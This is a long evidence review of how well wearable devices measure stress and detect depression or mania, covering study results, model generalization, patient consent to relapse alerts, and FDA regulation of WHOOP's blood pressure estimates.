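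The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance, so they could have picked the most striking of many possible results, but their options all gave much the same answer. Across the 15 versions of the data, b ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. Using the highest scores in each window instead of the average raised the mean b from 0.46 to 0.59. Sorting scores into Garmin's four categories did not reveal a strong link either.

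### Arousal is not emotion

In Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?*, Eiko Fried, the study's last author, gave the most familiar explanation. A wrist-worn device relies mostly on heart rate and its variability, so it can't tell whether the wearer is afraid or excited, stressed or sexually aroused. Fried's own device flagged him as stressed while he was working out and while he was excitedly catching up with a friend, according to Athletech News' *Smartwatch stress scores rarely match reality, researchers say*.

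Google's *How Fitbit can help you measure stress* describes the "body responses" that the company's watches detect as moments of "physical stress or excitement". A Google employee explains there that the body may respond to a promotion in the same way as to losing car keys.

Garmin tries to remove one source of confusion by not calculating a score when the wearer is moving. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*, a 2026 study of hospital staff who wore the same watch model, warns that posture and the body's daily rhythm may still affect the score. These effects could explain the large morning-to-evening rise among the Dutch students, but so could busier afternoons.

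*Are you stressed or just excited?* studied another group of Dutch students, comparing Garmin's stress score with the moods that 95 healthy university students were asked to report five times a day for 28 days. The score rose with pleasant moods of high or moderate intensity and fell as students felt calmer and more relaxed. It had no association with unpleasant moods, even highly aroused ones. Arousal alone doesn't explain this result, because a score that tracked arousal should also rise with stress.

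The researchers' explanation is that the score depends on the parasympathetic nervous system, which slows the heart during rest and digestion, and not on the sympathetic system. A high score would then mean that the wearer is not relaxed, which is also true of someone enjoying a party. They conclude that the name "Stress Score" is incorrect and misleading to consumers. The "not relaxed" reading would be easier to accept if strong negative moods had also raised the score, though such moods may have been too rare among healthy students for an effect to show up.

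Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a different device in *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*. They gave 39 adults a WHOOP wristband for three months and asked them every day whether they had felt stressed. PepsiCo, which employs the researchers, paid for the study. Average overnight heart rate variability, the main input to many stress and readiness scores, was 63.5 milliseconds on days with stress and 63.1 on days without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Alcohol lowered it from 66.2 to 54.5, and it was also lower when people felt ill. It was slightly lower on days when people felt energised, although wearables usually present a low value as a bad sign.

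This study is weaker than the Garmin one. It pooled everyone's days without separating day-to-day changes within each person from differences between people, which are large enough to hide a modest effect. It also compared feelings during the day with readings taken during sleep. The effect of alcohol was still easy to see in the same data, so the sensor was detecting something real, but not stress.

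### Other explanations for the gap

The watch and the survey may both work but measure different things. The best evidence for this comes from a laboratory, where researchers know when the stressful part begins. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 29 people and a preregistered study with 60, using the same model of watch and a chest strap that records an ECG. Garmin's score differed significantly between rest and mentally stressful tasks, and it correlated with the chest strap's measurements, but it was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people felt. Heart rate, which any cheap fitness band can show, had the strongest association with felt stress.

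The score can distinguish a demanding task from rest when someone is sitting in a laboratory, which is evidence that it is not just noise. Siepe and colleagues also cite a study in which the watch's heart rate and stress readings stayed high for some time after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. A score that detects changes the wearer has not noticed could help predict illness, as they point out, but it would be a poor guide to what the wearer feels.

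The algorithm, developed by Firstbeat Technologies, may also be at fault, but outsiders can't check because its public description is too vague for anyone to reproduce the score. When Siepe and colleagues plotted a million raw scores, they found an unnatural break at 25, the highest value that Garmin counts as "no stress". About 57% of the scores were at or below it. They speculate that the company may have wanted to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. That would make sense for a consumer product, but it would throw away information that researchers and doctors need.

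The sample could also have weakened the association. The project excluded students with moderate or high levels of depression, those in treatment for it, and those with mania, substance-use problems or serious suicidal thoughts. The remaining students rated their stress at 2.4 out of 7 on average, so many answers were bunched at the bottom of the scale and varied little. The match between score and survey was no better or worse for students with more depressive symptoms. It remains unknown whether the score does better in people with severe depression.

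The typical student missed about a third of the surveys, and about 42% of the watch's stress readings were missing. If students ignored their phones on their worst days, the most informative answers would be missing. A single survey question is also a crude measure of stress.

These problems seem too small to explain the weak association between the stress score and people's own stress ratings. The sleep data had the most gaps (46%) and also relied on one question, yet showed a clear association. Even if half of the variation in both the stress answers and the watch scores were random error, correcting for it would only double the standardised association to 0.052, which is still close to zero.

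The study shows that the stress score hardly changed when students reported feeling stressed. One common summary, given in Leiden University's announcement, goes too far by reporting that owners rarely felt stressed when their devices indicated stress. The students rarely reported much stress at any time, so the same would be true of a much more accurate watch.

### Testing models on people they have never seen

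Garmin's algorithm is closed, but researchers have published many open models for detecting stress, often with high reported accuracy. Liu and Ning surveyed models that read skin conductance and tested many of them under the same conditions. According to their survey, reported accuracies on WESAD, the dataset researchers use most, range from 65.9% to 98.6%.

The WESAD dataset contains about two hours of recordings from each of 15 people, who read, watched funny clips, meditated and went through a mock job interview with mental arithmetic. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* (Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of stress detection in students. Of these, 84 reused existing data, and about 67 of those used WESAD. About half of the reviewed studies therefore depend on the same 12 men and three women. Only four of the 134 justified their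 sample size.

How researchers split their data into training and test sets matters as much as how much data they have. Skin conductance differs a lot between people. If a model is trained on some of a person's recordings and tested on others, it can do well partly because it has learned that person's patterns, which won't help it with a new customer. Liu and Ning report that on one emotion dataset, accuracy was 21.6 percentage points higher when the same people appeared in both the training and test data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training on everyone except one person, testing on that person, and repeating the process for each person in the dataset.

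Information from the test data can leak into a model in subtler ways. In one study that reported 100% accuracy, the researchers used the labels of all the recordings, including the test recordings, to decide how to compress the signals.

Accuracy is also a bad yardstick when one state is more common than the other. In Liu and Ning's version of WESAD, 326 half-minute segments count as stress and 1,147 do not, so a model that always answers "no stress" is right 78% of the time. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead:

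MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "stress" and "no stress" answers, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of missed cases. A perfect model scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a model that does worse than guessing scores below 0. A model that always gives the same answer gets no credit, even if that answer is usually correct.

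Liu and Ning tested models on five datasets, which together cover 95 people. The table gives results for the best model overall, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The third column shows how well it did on people who were in the dataset it trained on but were left out of training. The last column shows its best result after training on one of the other four datasets.

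| Dataset | What people did | MCC, trained on same dataset | MCC, best single other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | Mock interview, clips, meditation | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| AffectiveROAD | Drove in real traffic | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Neuro | Physical, mental and emotional tasks | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| EmpaticaE4Stress | Simulated office work | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| MAUS | Memory task | 0.32 | 0.19 |

WESAD, which much of the field relies on, is much easier than the other datasets, and its result also transfers least well. When the random forest was trained on the other four datasets together, its score on WESAD fell from 0.74 to 0.20. In the same test on the driving data, the score fell only from 0.42 to 0.33. The last column also overstates how well the models would perform in a product, because nobody launching one would know in advance which training data would work best.

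Adding training data did not reliably improve results. For three of the five datasets, the random forest did worse when trained on the best pair of datasets than on the best single one. A neural network trained on the memory task and the simulated office work scored −0.49 on WESAD, which means it tended to mistake stress for calm and calm for stress. The driving dataset was the best training source for the office dataset, and vice versa, probably because both contain continuous, fairly natural activity.

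The model from the first section that labeled nearly everything as stress was trained on the memory task and tested on WESAD. Two-thirds of the memory-task segments count as stress, compared with 22% in WESAD, which may have led the model to predict stress too often. At its error rates, about 22% of its stress flags on WESAD would be correct. That matches the share of stress in the data, so a flag would give the wearer no information.

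The researchers also took a neural network trained on four datasets, trained it a little more on labelled recordings from people in the fifth, and tested it on a different person from the fifth. Averaged over the five datasets, this fine-tuning raised the MCC from 0.22 to 0.41, the same as training and testing within one dataset. The network had apparently learned something general about stress that only needed adjusting. The researchers did not try fine-tuning the random forest.

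The fix is expensive for a company selling watches, though, because it requires labelled recordings from the setting in which customers will use the watch. For most people that setting is ordinary life, where nobody labels the recordings. The company may also have to adjust the model for each wearer, since Tutunji and colleagues (2023) found that stress is easiest to detect by comparing people with their own data. The recovered score of 0.41 is also modest.

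Hardware is another source of variation. Of the 23 datasets in Liu and Ning's catalogue released since 2018, 18 include recordings from the same research wristband, the Empatica E4. In *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearables* (2025), researchers used laboratory equipment, a chest strap, the E4 and a Garmin watch to record 35 students during three stressful tasks. The laboratory equipment did best, and the results varied with both the device and the model.

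### From the laboratory to daily life

*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 kinds of model on 19 emotion datasets, using skin conductance and optical pulse signals. The models had to estimate both arousal and valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Stress is roughly high arousal with unpleasant valence, so a device that gets only arousal right can't tell stress from excitement.

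Singh and colleagues measured performance with F1, an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value that is low if either is low. On WESAD, the best models reached 0.91 for arousal and 0.98 for valence. In a 13-week study of students in daily life, the best results were 0.82 for arousal and 0.41 for valence. Among adults with alcohol use disorder, also in daily life, they were 0.83 and 0.47. One would expect these two daily-life results if wrist sensors can detect how activated people are but not whether they are enjoying it. However, the results on another daily-life dataset were 0.81 for arousal and 0.94 for valence, so the pattern does not always hold.

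Results also depended on how the datasets labeled stress. Some label a recording by what the researchers did to the participant, for example marking a mock interview as stress, while others use what the participant reported. Models trained on the first kind of label reached at best 0.63 on the second. Similarly, Rosenbach and colleagues found that the Garmin watch detected stressful tasks better than it detected how people felt about them.

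Singh and colleagues are more optimistic about transfer than Liu and Ning. Their models trained on real-life data scored up to 0.79 on laboratory data, for example. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of metric. On the memory-task dataset, a model that labelled every segment as stress would have an F1 of 0.80 but an MCC of zero. The FEEL figures also come from the best of several models. Strangely, models trained on real-life data did much worse on other real-life data (0.49) than on laboratory data, which suggests that the scores depend a good deal on how easy each test was.

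In daily life, it is also hard to tell when stress happened. In *Evaluation of Stress Detection as Time Series Events*, Skat-Rørdam, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) used two datasets in which people pressed a button on their wristband when they felt stressed. One came from 11 adults with alcohol use disorder and the other from young people aged 10 to 16 with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). A button press marks a single instant, but stress builds up and fades. Under ordinary F1, a model that flagged stress a minute early would get no credit, and the model they tested scored zero on both datasets.

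They propose a version of F1 that counts a flag as correct if a button press falls within a chosen time window around it. For the young people with OCD, the model's score rose from 0.06 with a ten-second window to 0.31 with five minutes and 0.46 with 20 minutes. Random guessing scored 0.10 with the 20-minute window, so the model did better than chance. However, a wide window can make even random guesses score well. In a driving dataset where people were stressed more than half the time, random guesses got a perfect score at 20 minutes.

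The model was a general forecasting model from Google, and the researchers also gave it the wearer's earlier button presses, which no watch would have. They acknowledge that this can raise its predictions around the times when people pressed. The 0.46 is therefore evidence about the yardstick more than about what a watch could do alone.

Everyday stress detection is hard because reported stress is rare. The adults with alcohol use disorder pressed the button 409 times in 1,698 hours, or about once every four hours. If those hours are divided into half-minute segments, only about one in 500 contains a press. A hypothetical model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, much better than anything in Liu and Ning's transfer tests, would raise about 12 false flags an hour, and fewer than 2% of its flags would be real. If each press stood for ten minutes of stress, about 27% of the flags would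 be real. The assumed duration of stress therefore changes the device's apparent accuracy more than most improvements to the model would.

### What a false stress reading does to the wearer

The studies above compared scores with feelings but did not follow what people did after a wrong score, so claims about harm rely more on reasoning than on measurement. The effects of a false stress reading are less obvious than those of a false seizure alarm, which can send a relative running upstairs at night.

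Wearers may blame the wrong cause for a high stress score. Heart rate variability drops after a few drinks, for example, and someone whose device reports this as stress may blame their job. Ungaro and colleagues describe typical app messages that tell users to take it easy because their variability fell overnight, and they urge caution with such recommendations. Someone who follows the advice might skip a run or a party that would have done them good.

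A falsely low score may be worse. A student who is barely coping and sees "low stress" on their watch could decide that they are overreacting. The watch makes this error often enough to matter, given that the predicted score for an extremely stressed student at midday is only 49.

Both errors are more convincing because the number looks objective. Canali, De Marchi and Aliverti, in *Wearable Technologies and Stress*, describe how people present wearables as a more accurate and objective way to measure stress. Fried doubts that "objective" is the right label even for the data that researchers use. The WARN-D team considered that a number on the wrist might upset people, and excluded students who would have found it stressful to see the watch's estimate of the calories they had burned.

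Errors do more harm when a reading triggers an intervention. Skat-Rørdam and colleagues note that for someone with OCD, an app that interrupts too often may be more disruptive than one that misses an occasional episode, whereas in suicide prevention a missed event could have severe consequences. No single threshold suits both cases, and a general-purpose watch cannot identify which one applies to its wearer.

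Consent to a stress score is hard to call informed when the word "stress" on the screen has a different meaning in the manual. In TechRadar's *I'm a smartwatch expert*, the reviewer asked the AI coach in WHOOP's app what its stress metric meant and learned that it is physiological and not based on the user's emotions. The reviewer takes this as a reason to think that headlines calling smartwatches useless were unfair. The coach's explanation is accurate, but the reviewer had to ask for it. A plainer label, such as "not relaxed", would be easy for manufacturers to adopt.

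Google's Fitbit watches do better in one respect. After a body response, the watch prompts the wearer to check in and reflect on it, so the wearer decides whether it was stress or excitement. The prompt doesn't help anyone else who sees the scores interpret them. Garmin describes a project in which 50 offshore wind workers wore its watches for 28 days, partly to reduce risks and increase efficiency. Someone on shore could not tell from those scores whether a worker had had a stressful shift or good news at home.

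## Mood: predicting depression and mania from wristband data

Stress scores are meant to reflect how someone feels at the moment. Mood models instead use days or weeks of data on sleep, movement and heart rate to estimate whether the wearer would score above a cutoff on a symptom questionnaire, or whether a clinician would diagnose an episode. Mood is a more promising target because depression and mania change how people sleep and move, and a wristband measures both fairly well. In the Garmin study, the watch's sleep data matched students' own reports far better than its stress score did.

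Much of the research concerns bipolar disorder, in which periods of depression alternate with mania (very high mood and energy, little sleep, often reckless behaviour) or its milder form, hypomania. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies. Depressed patients tended to travel less and sleep later and less regularly, while manic patients slept less and moved more. The review puts the suicide rate in bipolar disorder at 20 times that of the general population. Most episodes begin between appointments, so an early warning could be valuable.

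### The Fitbit study

In *Digital phenotyping in bipolar disorder* (published online in 2024), Lipschitz, Lin and colleagues followed 54 adults with bipolar disorder who wore a Fitbit for nine months. Every two weeks the participants filled in two questionnaires. The PHQ-8 covers symptoms of depression, and a score of 10 or more out of 24 suggests a depressive episode. The Altman Self-Rating Mania Scale covers five symptoms, such as talkativeness and needing less sleep, and a score of 6 or more out of 20 suggests mania or hypomania. The study used these scores as its reference standard.

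Software reduced each two-week period of Fitbit data to 17 numbers, including average steps, resting heart rate, median bedtime and time in deep sleep. A model used these to estimate whether each questionnaire score was above its cutoff. The model estimated how patients had been during the same two weeks and did not forecast the next two, although the researchers call this prediction.

They trained the model on roughly the first 84% of each patient's fortnights and tested it on the rest, about three per patient. This is a sensible way to split the data, since a model in a clinic would also have to learn from the past. However, every patient in the test had also been in the training data, so the results don't show how the model would do with a new patient. The best of the seven methods they compared combines a random forest with an adjustment for each patient. In simplified form:

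log-odds of a high score = forest's reading of the Fitbit data + patient's own adjustment

The table shows its results on the 156 test fortnights. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| | Depression | Mania or hypomania |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnights above the cutoff | 59 | 15 |
| Correctly flagged | 42 | 12 |
| False alerts | 14 | 14 |
| Sensitivity | 71.2% | 80.0% |
| Specificity | 85.6% | 90.1% |
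| Positive predictive value | 75% | 46% |
| Accuracy | 80.1% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy of a model that never raises an alert | 62.2% | 90.4% |

Lipschitz and colleagues argue that a clinician who knew of an "89% likelihood" of mania would certainly contact the patient. But 89% is the share of all fortnights that the model classified correctly, and most of those were free of mania. After an alert, the chance of mania was 12 in 26, or 46%. That is enough to justify phoning the patient, but not changing their medication without talking to them first. The mania result is based on only 15 fortnights, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 60% to 100%.

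Adjusting the model to each patient raises another problem. Some patients are depressed much of the time, and a model adjusted to them can do well without detecting any change in their behaviour. A fair check would be a comparison with a model that uses each patient's past scores but no Fitbit data, which the researchers did not include. Doctors usually know which patients are often depressed, but they need help noticing when someone's state changes.

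### What later studies found

Wu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) tested a similar approach on 24 people with bipolar disorder in *Using Wearable Device and Machine Learning to Predict Mood Symptoms*. Kutcher and colleagues give the results as AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen episode than to a randomly chosen period without one. Guessing scores 0.5. The depression result held up, with an AUROC of 0.89, close to the 0.86 in the Fitbit study. The mania result looks fragile. Its AUROC was 0.88, but its F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, was only 0.25, so at least one of those two must have been 25% or lower.

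Mood forecasts quickly become less accurate further into the future. Kutcher and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lim and colleagues in South Korea, which used 36 measures of sleep and body-clock timing from 111 patients with bipolar disorder to predict their state the next day. The AUROC was 0.80 for depression, 0.95 for hypomania and 0.98 for mania. These results are probably partly due to episodes lasting for days or weeks, so someone who is manic today will usually be manic tomorrow. When the same researchers tried to predict depressive episodes a week ahead, in patients with either bipolar disorder or major depression, the AUROC was between 0.565 and 0.581, barely better than guessing.

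Other studies have found earlier signs. *The Dynamics of Mood in Bipolar Disorder*, a 2025 review, describes an algorithm that flagged unusual shifts in patients' activity about 11 days before depression and 16 days before hypomania. That much warning would give a doctor time to act, provided that similar shifts are rare when no episode follows.

*Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder* (Halabi, Alda and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large study. It followed 178 Canadian outpatients for an average of 540 days, during which they wore an Oura ring and received the Altman scale every week. The researchers used a stricter cutoff of 10, which 43 patients reached at least once. They trained models on some of these 43 patients and tested them on the others, which is a harder test than the Fitbit study's. The best wearable model had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity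 of 88%, and 66% of its alerts were correct. Like the Fitbit model, it detected current symptoms and did not forecast later ones.

The 66% depends on how the researchers selected their data. Symptoms were present in 20.4% of the data they analysed, which excluded everyone who never reached the cutoff. The 133 symptomatic intervals lasted 10.7 days on average, or about 1,400 of the roughly 96,000 days of follow-up (1.5%). At that rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about one alert in ten would be correct. Missed questionnaires probably hid some symptomatic days, so the true rate may be somewhat higher. But the researchers also picked the alert threshold that worked best on the test data, which inflates the model's measured performance.

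Its main clue was that activity, sleep and mood became more regular during symptomatic intervals. Kutcher and colleagues found the opposite for activity in mania, which earlier studies had described as more variable. One possible explanation is that the symptomatic intervals were short, and a short stretch of data can score as more regular because of its length alone. This would matter only if the stretches of data varied in length, and the published description is unclear about that.

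The choice of cutoff matters even more. When Halabi and colleagues lowered it to 6, as in the Fitbit study, the number of symptomatic intervals rose from 133 to 392. A sleep model trained with the lower cutoff was about as accurate overall, but its risk estimates had almost no correlation with those of the first model (0.016), so the two models were flagging different weeks.

The questionnaire is a weak reference for mania. Halabi and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of people recognised that they had ever had a manic or hypomanic episode, compared with over 80% for depression. Wearables are attractive mainly because they don't depend on the wearer's insight, yet both studies graded theirs against the wearer's own answers. If the ring picked up a real episode that the patient denied, the study would have counted it as a false alert. In the Canadian study, three daily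 ratings of mood, energy and anxiety did about as well as the ring, though the ratings had an advantage because they were self-reports judged against another self-report.

### New years and new people

Kutcher and colleagues found that none of the prediction models in their review had been tested on data from outside the original study. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt at such a test for depression in *GLOBEM Dataset*. They gave Fitbits and a phone-tracking app to 497 American undergraduates for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021, with some students taking part in more than one year. They tested 18 algorithms, nine of them from earlier depression studies, on data from years the algorithms had not been trained on. The task was to identify students who reported at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety.

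The algorithms could "barely generalize". The best one, which the team designed to generalize, improved balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) by 15.9% over the baseline. Xu and colleagues call this far from good enough for practical use. The pandemic made the test harder because students' daily steps fell by nearly half in the 2020 lockdown. A model that had learned to associate few steps with depression could have flagged many students who were not depressed.

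Recent papers still treat this as an unsolved problem. *PULSE* (2026), which gives a large language model tools for looking up a person's behaviour, describes many of the GLOBEM team's cross-dataset results as near chance. *OAK-Mind* (2026) cites a study in which predictions of depression from location data were much worse in a large, varied sample than in a smaller group of students.

A model trained on the wearer's own data has two advantages. It can compare new readings with what is normal for them. Five hundred steps by noon may be ordinary for an office worker but a bad sign for a postal worker. It may also have learned what that person's episodes look like, which matters because one person may sleep 11 hours a night when depressed and another may wake at four.

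Knowing what is normal for a person may not be enough to detect their episodes. Xu and colleagues gave the algorithms each measure scaled to the student's own usual range as well as the raw numbers, and the algorithms still did badly on new data. To learn what someone's episodes look like, a model needs labeled data from past episodes, and someone who has never sought care starts with none. The Fitbit model had about 15 questionnaires from each patient, collected over roughly seven months, before its test. But 24 of the 54 patients never scored above the mania cutoff, so the model had no example of their mania to learn from.

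### Screening people who never sought care

The most favorable screening figures come from *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression*, in which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) pooled 16 studies and found a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 93% for telling patients with depression from healthy people. They also cite a World Health Organization figure of more than 350 million people with depression, or about 4% of the world's population.

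Suppose a watch maker turns on such a model for 10,000 adults, 400 of whom have depression. It flags 356 of the 400 and misses 44. It also flags 7% of the other 9,600 people, which is 672 false alerts. About 35% of the people it flags have depression.

Real screening would almost certainly be less accurate. Eleven of the 16 studies used the same public dataset of 55 people, 23 of them patients. Clear cases and healthy volunteers are also easier to tell apart than a watch maker's customers, who include new parents, night-shift workers and people with flu. These people may sleep badly and move little without being depressed. Liu and colleagues found a sensitivity of 86% but a specificity of only 65% for forecasting depressive episodes. If 4% of the same 10,000 adults were about to have an episode, the model would correctly flag 344 of them and wrongly flag 3,360 others, so about 9% of its alerts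 would be correct.

A flag could prompt the wearer to fill in a questionnaire rather than lead to a diagnosis, and some people who would never have gone to a doctor might get help that way. But a company could also send the questionnaire to all 10,000 people. It takes a couple of minutes, and the model is often trained to predict its results.

The case for a wearable is stronger for mania than for depression, because people often don't recognise mania in themselves, but mania is also much rarer. Kutcher and colleagues estimate that bipolar disorder affects a little over 1% of people. If 100 of the 10,000 adults have it, and 15 of those are in a manic or hypomanic fortnight, a model as accurate as the Fitbit one would give about 12 real alerts and 990 false ones. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models in Predicting Clinical Outcomes in Bipolar Disorder*, a 2026 review, estimates that 37 million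 people have the disorder worldwide, which is under half a percent and would more than halve the number of real alerts. It makes far more sense to monitor people who already have a diagnosis and have asked to be monitored.

### Consent to a warning of relapse

Even for those patients, an alert can be unwelcome. Lipschitz and colleagues hope that their model could prompt clinicians to contact patients between appointments, so a doctor may learn of a possible relapse before the patient does. Some patients would be glad of that, while others would rather not know, or would want to hear it first. The news can also do harm, because a false warning of relapse can keep patients awake, and lost sleep can help to bring on mania.

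Few studies have given people such warnings. *Effectiveness of a Smartphone App With a Wearable Activity Tracker* (2020) tested an app that gave patients with mood disorders a daily mood prediction and an alert when their risk was rising. Only ten people who received the predictions remained in the analysis, and assignment to groups wasn't random, so the study can't show whether the warnings helped.

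At the error rates in the Fitbit study, a typical patient would get about two real mania alerts a year and slightly more than two false ones. In the Danish seizure trial, patients could cancel a false alarm by doing a sum on their phone. Patients have no similar way to dismiss a false mania alert. They will say they feel fine, but so do many people who are manic. A clinic that trusts the device more will give the patient's denial less weight, even though the denial would be correct about half the time.

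This matters most where the law allows treatment without consent. Kutcher and colleagues warn that continuous monitoring could be used for surveillance or coercion there. They also suggest that future models could treat missing data as a signal, since a depressed person may stop wearing the device. But taking the device off can be a refusal, as it can be with seizure wristbands, and a model built this way would count that refusal as a symptom. The evidence for the idea is also mixed. Among the Canadian patients, activity data had fewer gaps during symptomatic intervals (11.4% missing) than when patients were well (15.1%).

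Advance agreements are meant to deal with impaired judgement. While well, a person writes down what they want to happen when they become ill, such as who should get a call and which drugs they will accept. A self-binding directive also asks doctors to treat the person even if they object at the time. Dutch law recognises such directives. In a British survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, 82% of 565 people with bipolar disorder supported the idea. Most supporters said this was because their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. About 12% rejected it, some because they thought their judgement remained valid during episodes and some on human rights grounds.

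The survey asked about treatment, not wristbands. In a traditional directive, people who know the patient recognise that the agreed signs have appeared. With a wearable, the trigger could be an alert that is wrong more often than it is right. A sensible agreement would therefore let an alert start a conversation, but would require a clinician's assessment, or at least the view of someone who knows the patient, before anything happens against the patient's wishes.

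The agreement should also say who gets an alert first. A patient might choose to get it alone, with a message to their partner only if the patient hasn't replied within a day. A day may be too long for mania, and the patient is the best person to judge that while well. The agreement should state either that taking the device off doesn't count as a symptom or that the patient has agreed to a phone call if they take it off. It could also limit the data used, as Lipschitz and colleagues did by not using location or voice recordings.

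Finally, it should name the cutoff, because a patient who agrees to have their sister called during severe mania has not agreed to a call every time they have a good week. Lowering the cutoff from 10 to 6 on the Altman scale tripled the number of symptomatic intervals in the Canadian data, and a company could make a similar change in a software update.

Patients should also know that, according to Kutcher and colleagues, studies of remote monitoring in bipolar disorder have not yet shown a significant improvement in patient outcomes. MGH Psychiatry News' *Research at Brigham and Women's Hospital* reports that the Fitbit team is extending the work to people with depression alone, doing qualitative research on how to use the method in routine care, and seeking funding for a study of whether it helps patients.

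## WHOOP and the FDA: when a wearable must prove its accuracy

In the United States, a company must test a seizure alarm on patients and report how often it errs before selling it, but it can sell a stress score without publishing any error rate. The requirements differ mostly because of what the company says each product is for. A dispute over blood pressure in 2025 and 2026 tested that principle, and the resulting policy now covers stress scores and will shape how mood and memory features reach the market.

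### A blood pressure number on a fitness band

WHOOP sells screenless fitness bands by subscription. In May 2025 it launched Blood Pressure Insights. Once the wearer has calibrated the feature with an ordinary arm cuff, the app each morning estimates systolic pressure (when the heart beats) and diastolic pressure (when it rests). According to WHOOP, the software uses heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow patterns during sleep. The company trained it on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members. Stress scores use some of the same inputs.

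FDA officials met WHOOP twice that month, and on 14 July they sent it a *Warning Letter* (2025). US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. WHOOP had told the officials that it intended none of these. The FDA replied that, despite the company's disclaimers, estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension" (low and high blood pressure).

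The FDA also had supporting evidence. WHOOP's website advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights", the app showed the reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge, and some members used the feature to monitor their hypertension. The FDA had also cleared other blood pressure devices whose labels never mentioned hypertension, and it saw no reason to treat this one differently.

The second argument concerned risk. If the band gives a falsely low reading to someone with hypertension, a doctor who then measures high pressure may attribute it to nerves in the clinic ("white coat hypertension") and delay treatment, which could lead to a stroke or heart attack. A physically harmless band can therefore cause harm through a wrong reading. The same reasoning applies to a mood feature that reassures someone who is becoming depressed.

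Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that WHOOP would not switch the feature off. WHOOP's *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* relied on the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, under which software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. WHOOP also pointed out that Americans already use heart rate variability and stress scores in the same way. Elsewhere, it added that the FDA had not questioned the feature's accuracy. That is true, but the FDA's complaint was that WHOOP was selling the estimates without having submitted evidence for review.

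Some outsiders thought that the FDA had overreached. In FDA Law Blog's *Blood Pressure Rising*, lawyers objected that a product's status had long depended on its maker's claims, and that the FDA was now relying almost entirely on what the product measured. In *WHOOP, There It Is*, Karow (2026) argued that weight is as closely tied to diagnosing obesity as blood pressure is to diagnosing hypertension, yet shops sell bathroom scales without any FDA oversight.

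The comparison to a scale is a good objection to the FDA's theory, which has no obvious limit. It is a weaker objection to oversight, because a scale measures weight directly, while a wristband has to infer blood pressure from other signals. In *Top Things to Know*, a summary for the American Heart Association, Cohen and Brady (2025) call the accuracy and clinical usefulness of cuffless devices uncertain and note that the output often represents a change since calibration, not a direct measurement. The FDA might have had an easier argument if it had started with these limitations.

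Karow, who advises device companies, was just as critical of WHOOP. The company sold the blood pressure feature only in its top subscription tier, alongside features that the FDA had cleared, so customers could easily take it for a medical feature.

In September 2025 the FDA extended its warning to every brand. *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025) told the public to avoid unauthorised blood pressure features on smartwatches and rings, and said these features were not low risk. Meanwhile, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department includes the FDA, hoped every American would be using a wearable within four years. FDA Law Blog's *HHS Divided* (2025) described a disconnect between the two positions.

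### The guidance of January 2026

On 6 January 2026, less than four months after that warning, the FDA reversed itself. Its *General Wellness* (2026) is a guidance document, so it binds neither the agency nor companies, but it describes the two-part test a product must pass for the FDA to leave it alone.

The first part is intended use. A company may claim to support general health, without mentioning any disease, in areas such as sleep, fitness, "relaxation or stress management" and mental acuity. It may also claim that healthy habits can help people reduce the risk of a chronic disease, or live well with one, if experts generally accept the link. The FDA's example is software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety". A claim to help treat an anxiety disorder falls outside the policy.

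The second part is that the product must be low risk. It must not pierce the skin, sit inside the body, or use a technology, such as lasers, that could hurt someone unless specific controls are applied.

The new material concerns wearables that "estimate, infer, or output physiologic parameters" without entering the body. The FDA names four such parameters, and heart rate variability is one of them, along with blood pressure, blood oxygen and blood glucose. Besides being non-invasive and low risk, a product that shows them for wellness must meet these conditions:

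- The maker does not intend it for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease.
- It does not stand in for a device that the FDA has authorised.
- Nothing in its claims or outputs guides a specific medical decision.
- It does not show values that mimic clinical ones, unless the maker has validated them.

A product that meets the conditions may display trends and baselines, including "in relation to sleep, activity, stress, recovery, or similar wellness domains". An app that presents heart rate variability as a sign of stress therefore fits the policy's wording almost exactly.

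When a reading falls outside the range suited to wellness use, a wellness product may notify the wearer that seeing a health professional might help. The message may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, or include a clinical threshold or treatment advice. The product also may not send ongoing alerts for managing a disease.

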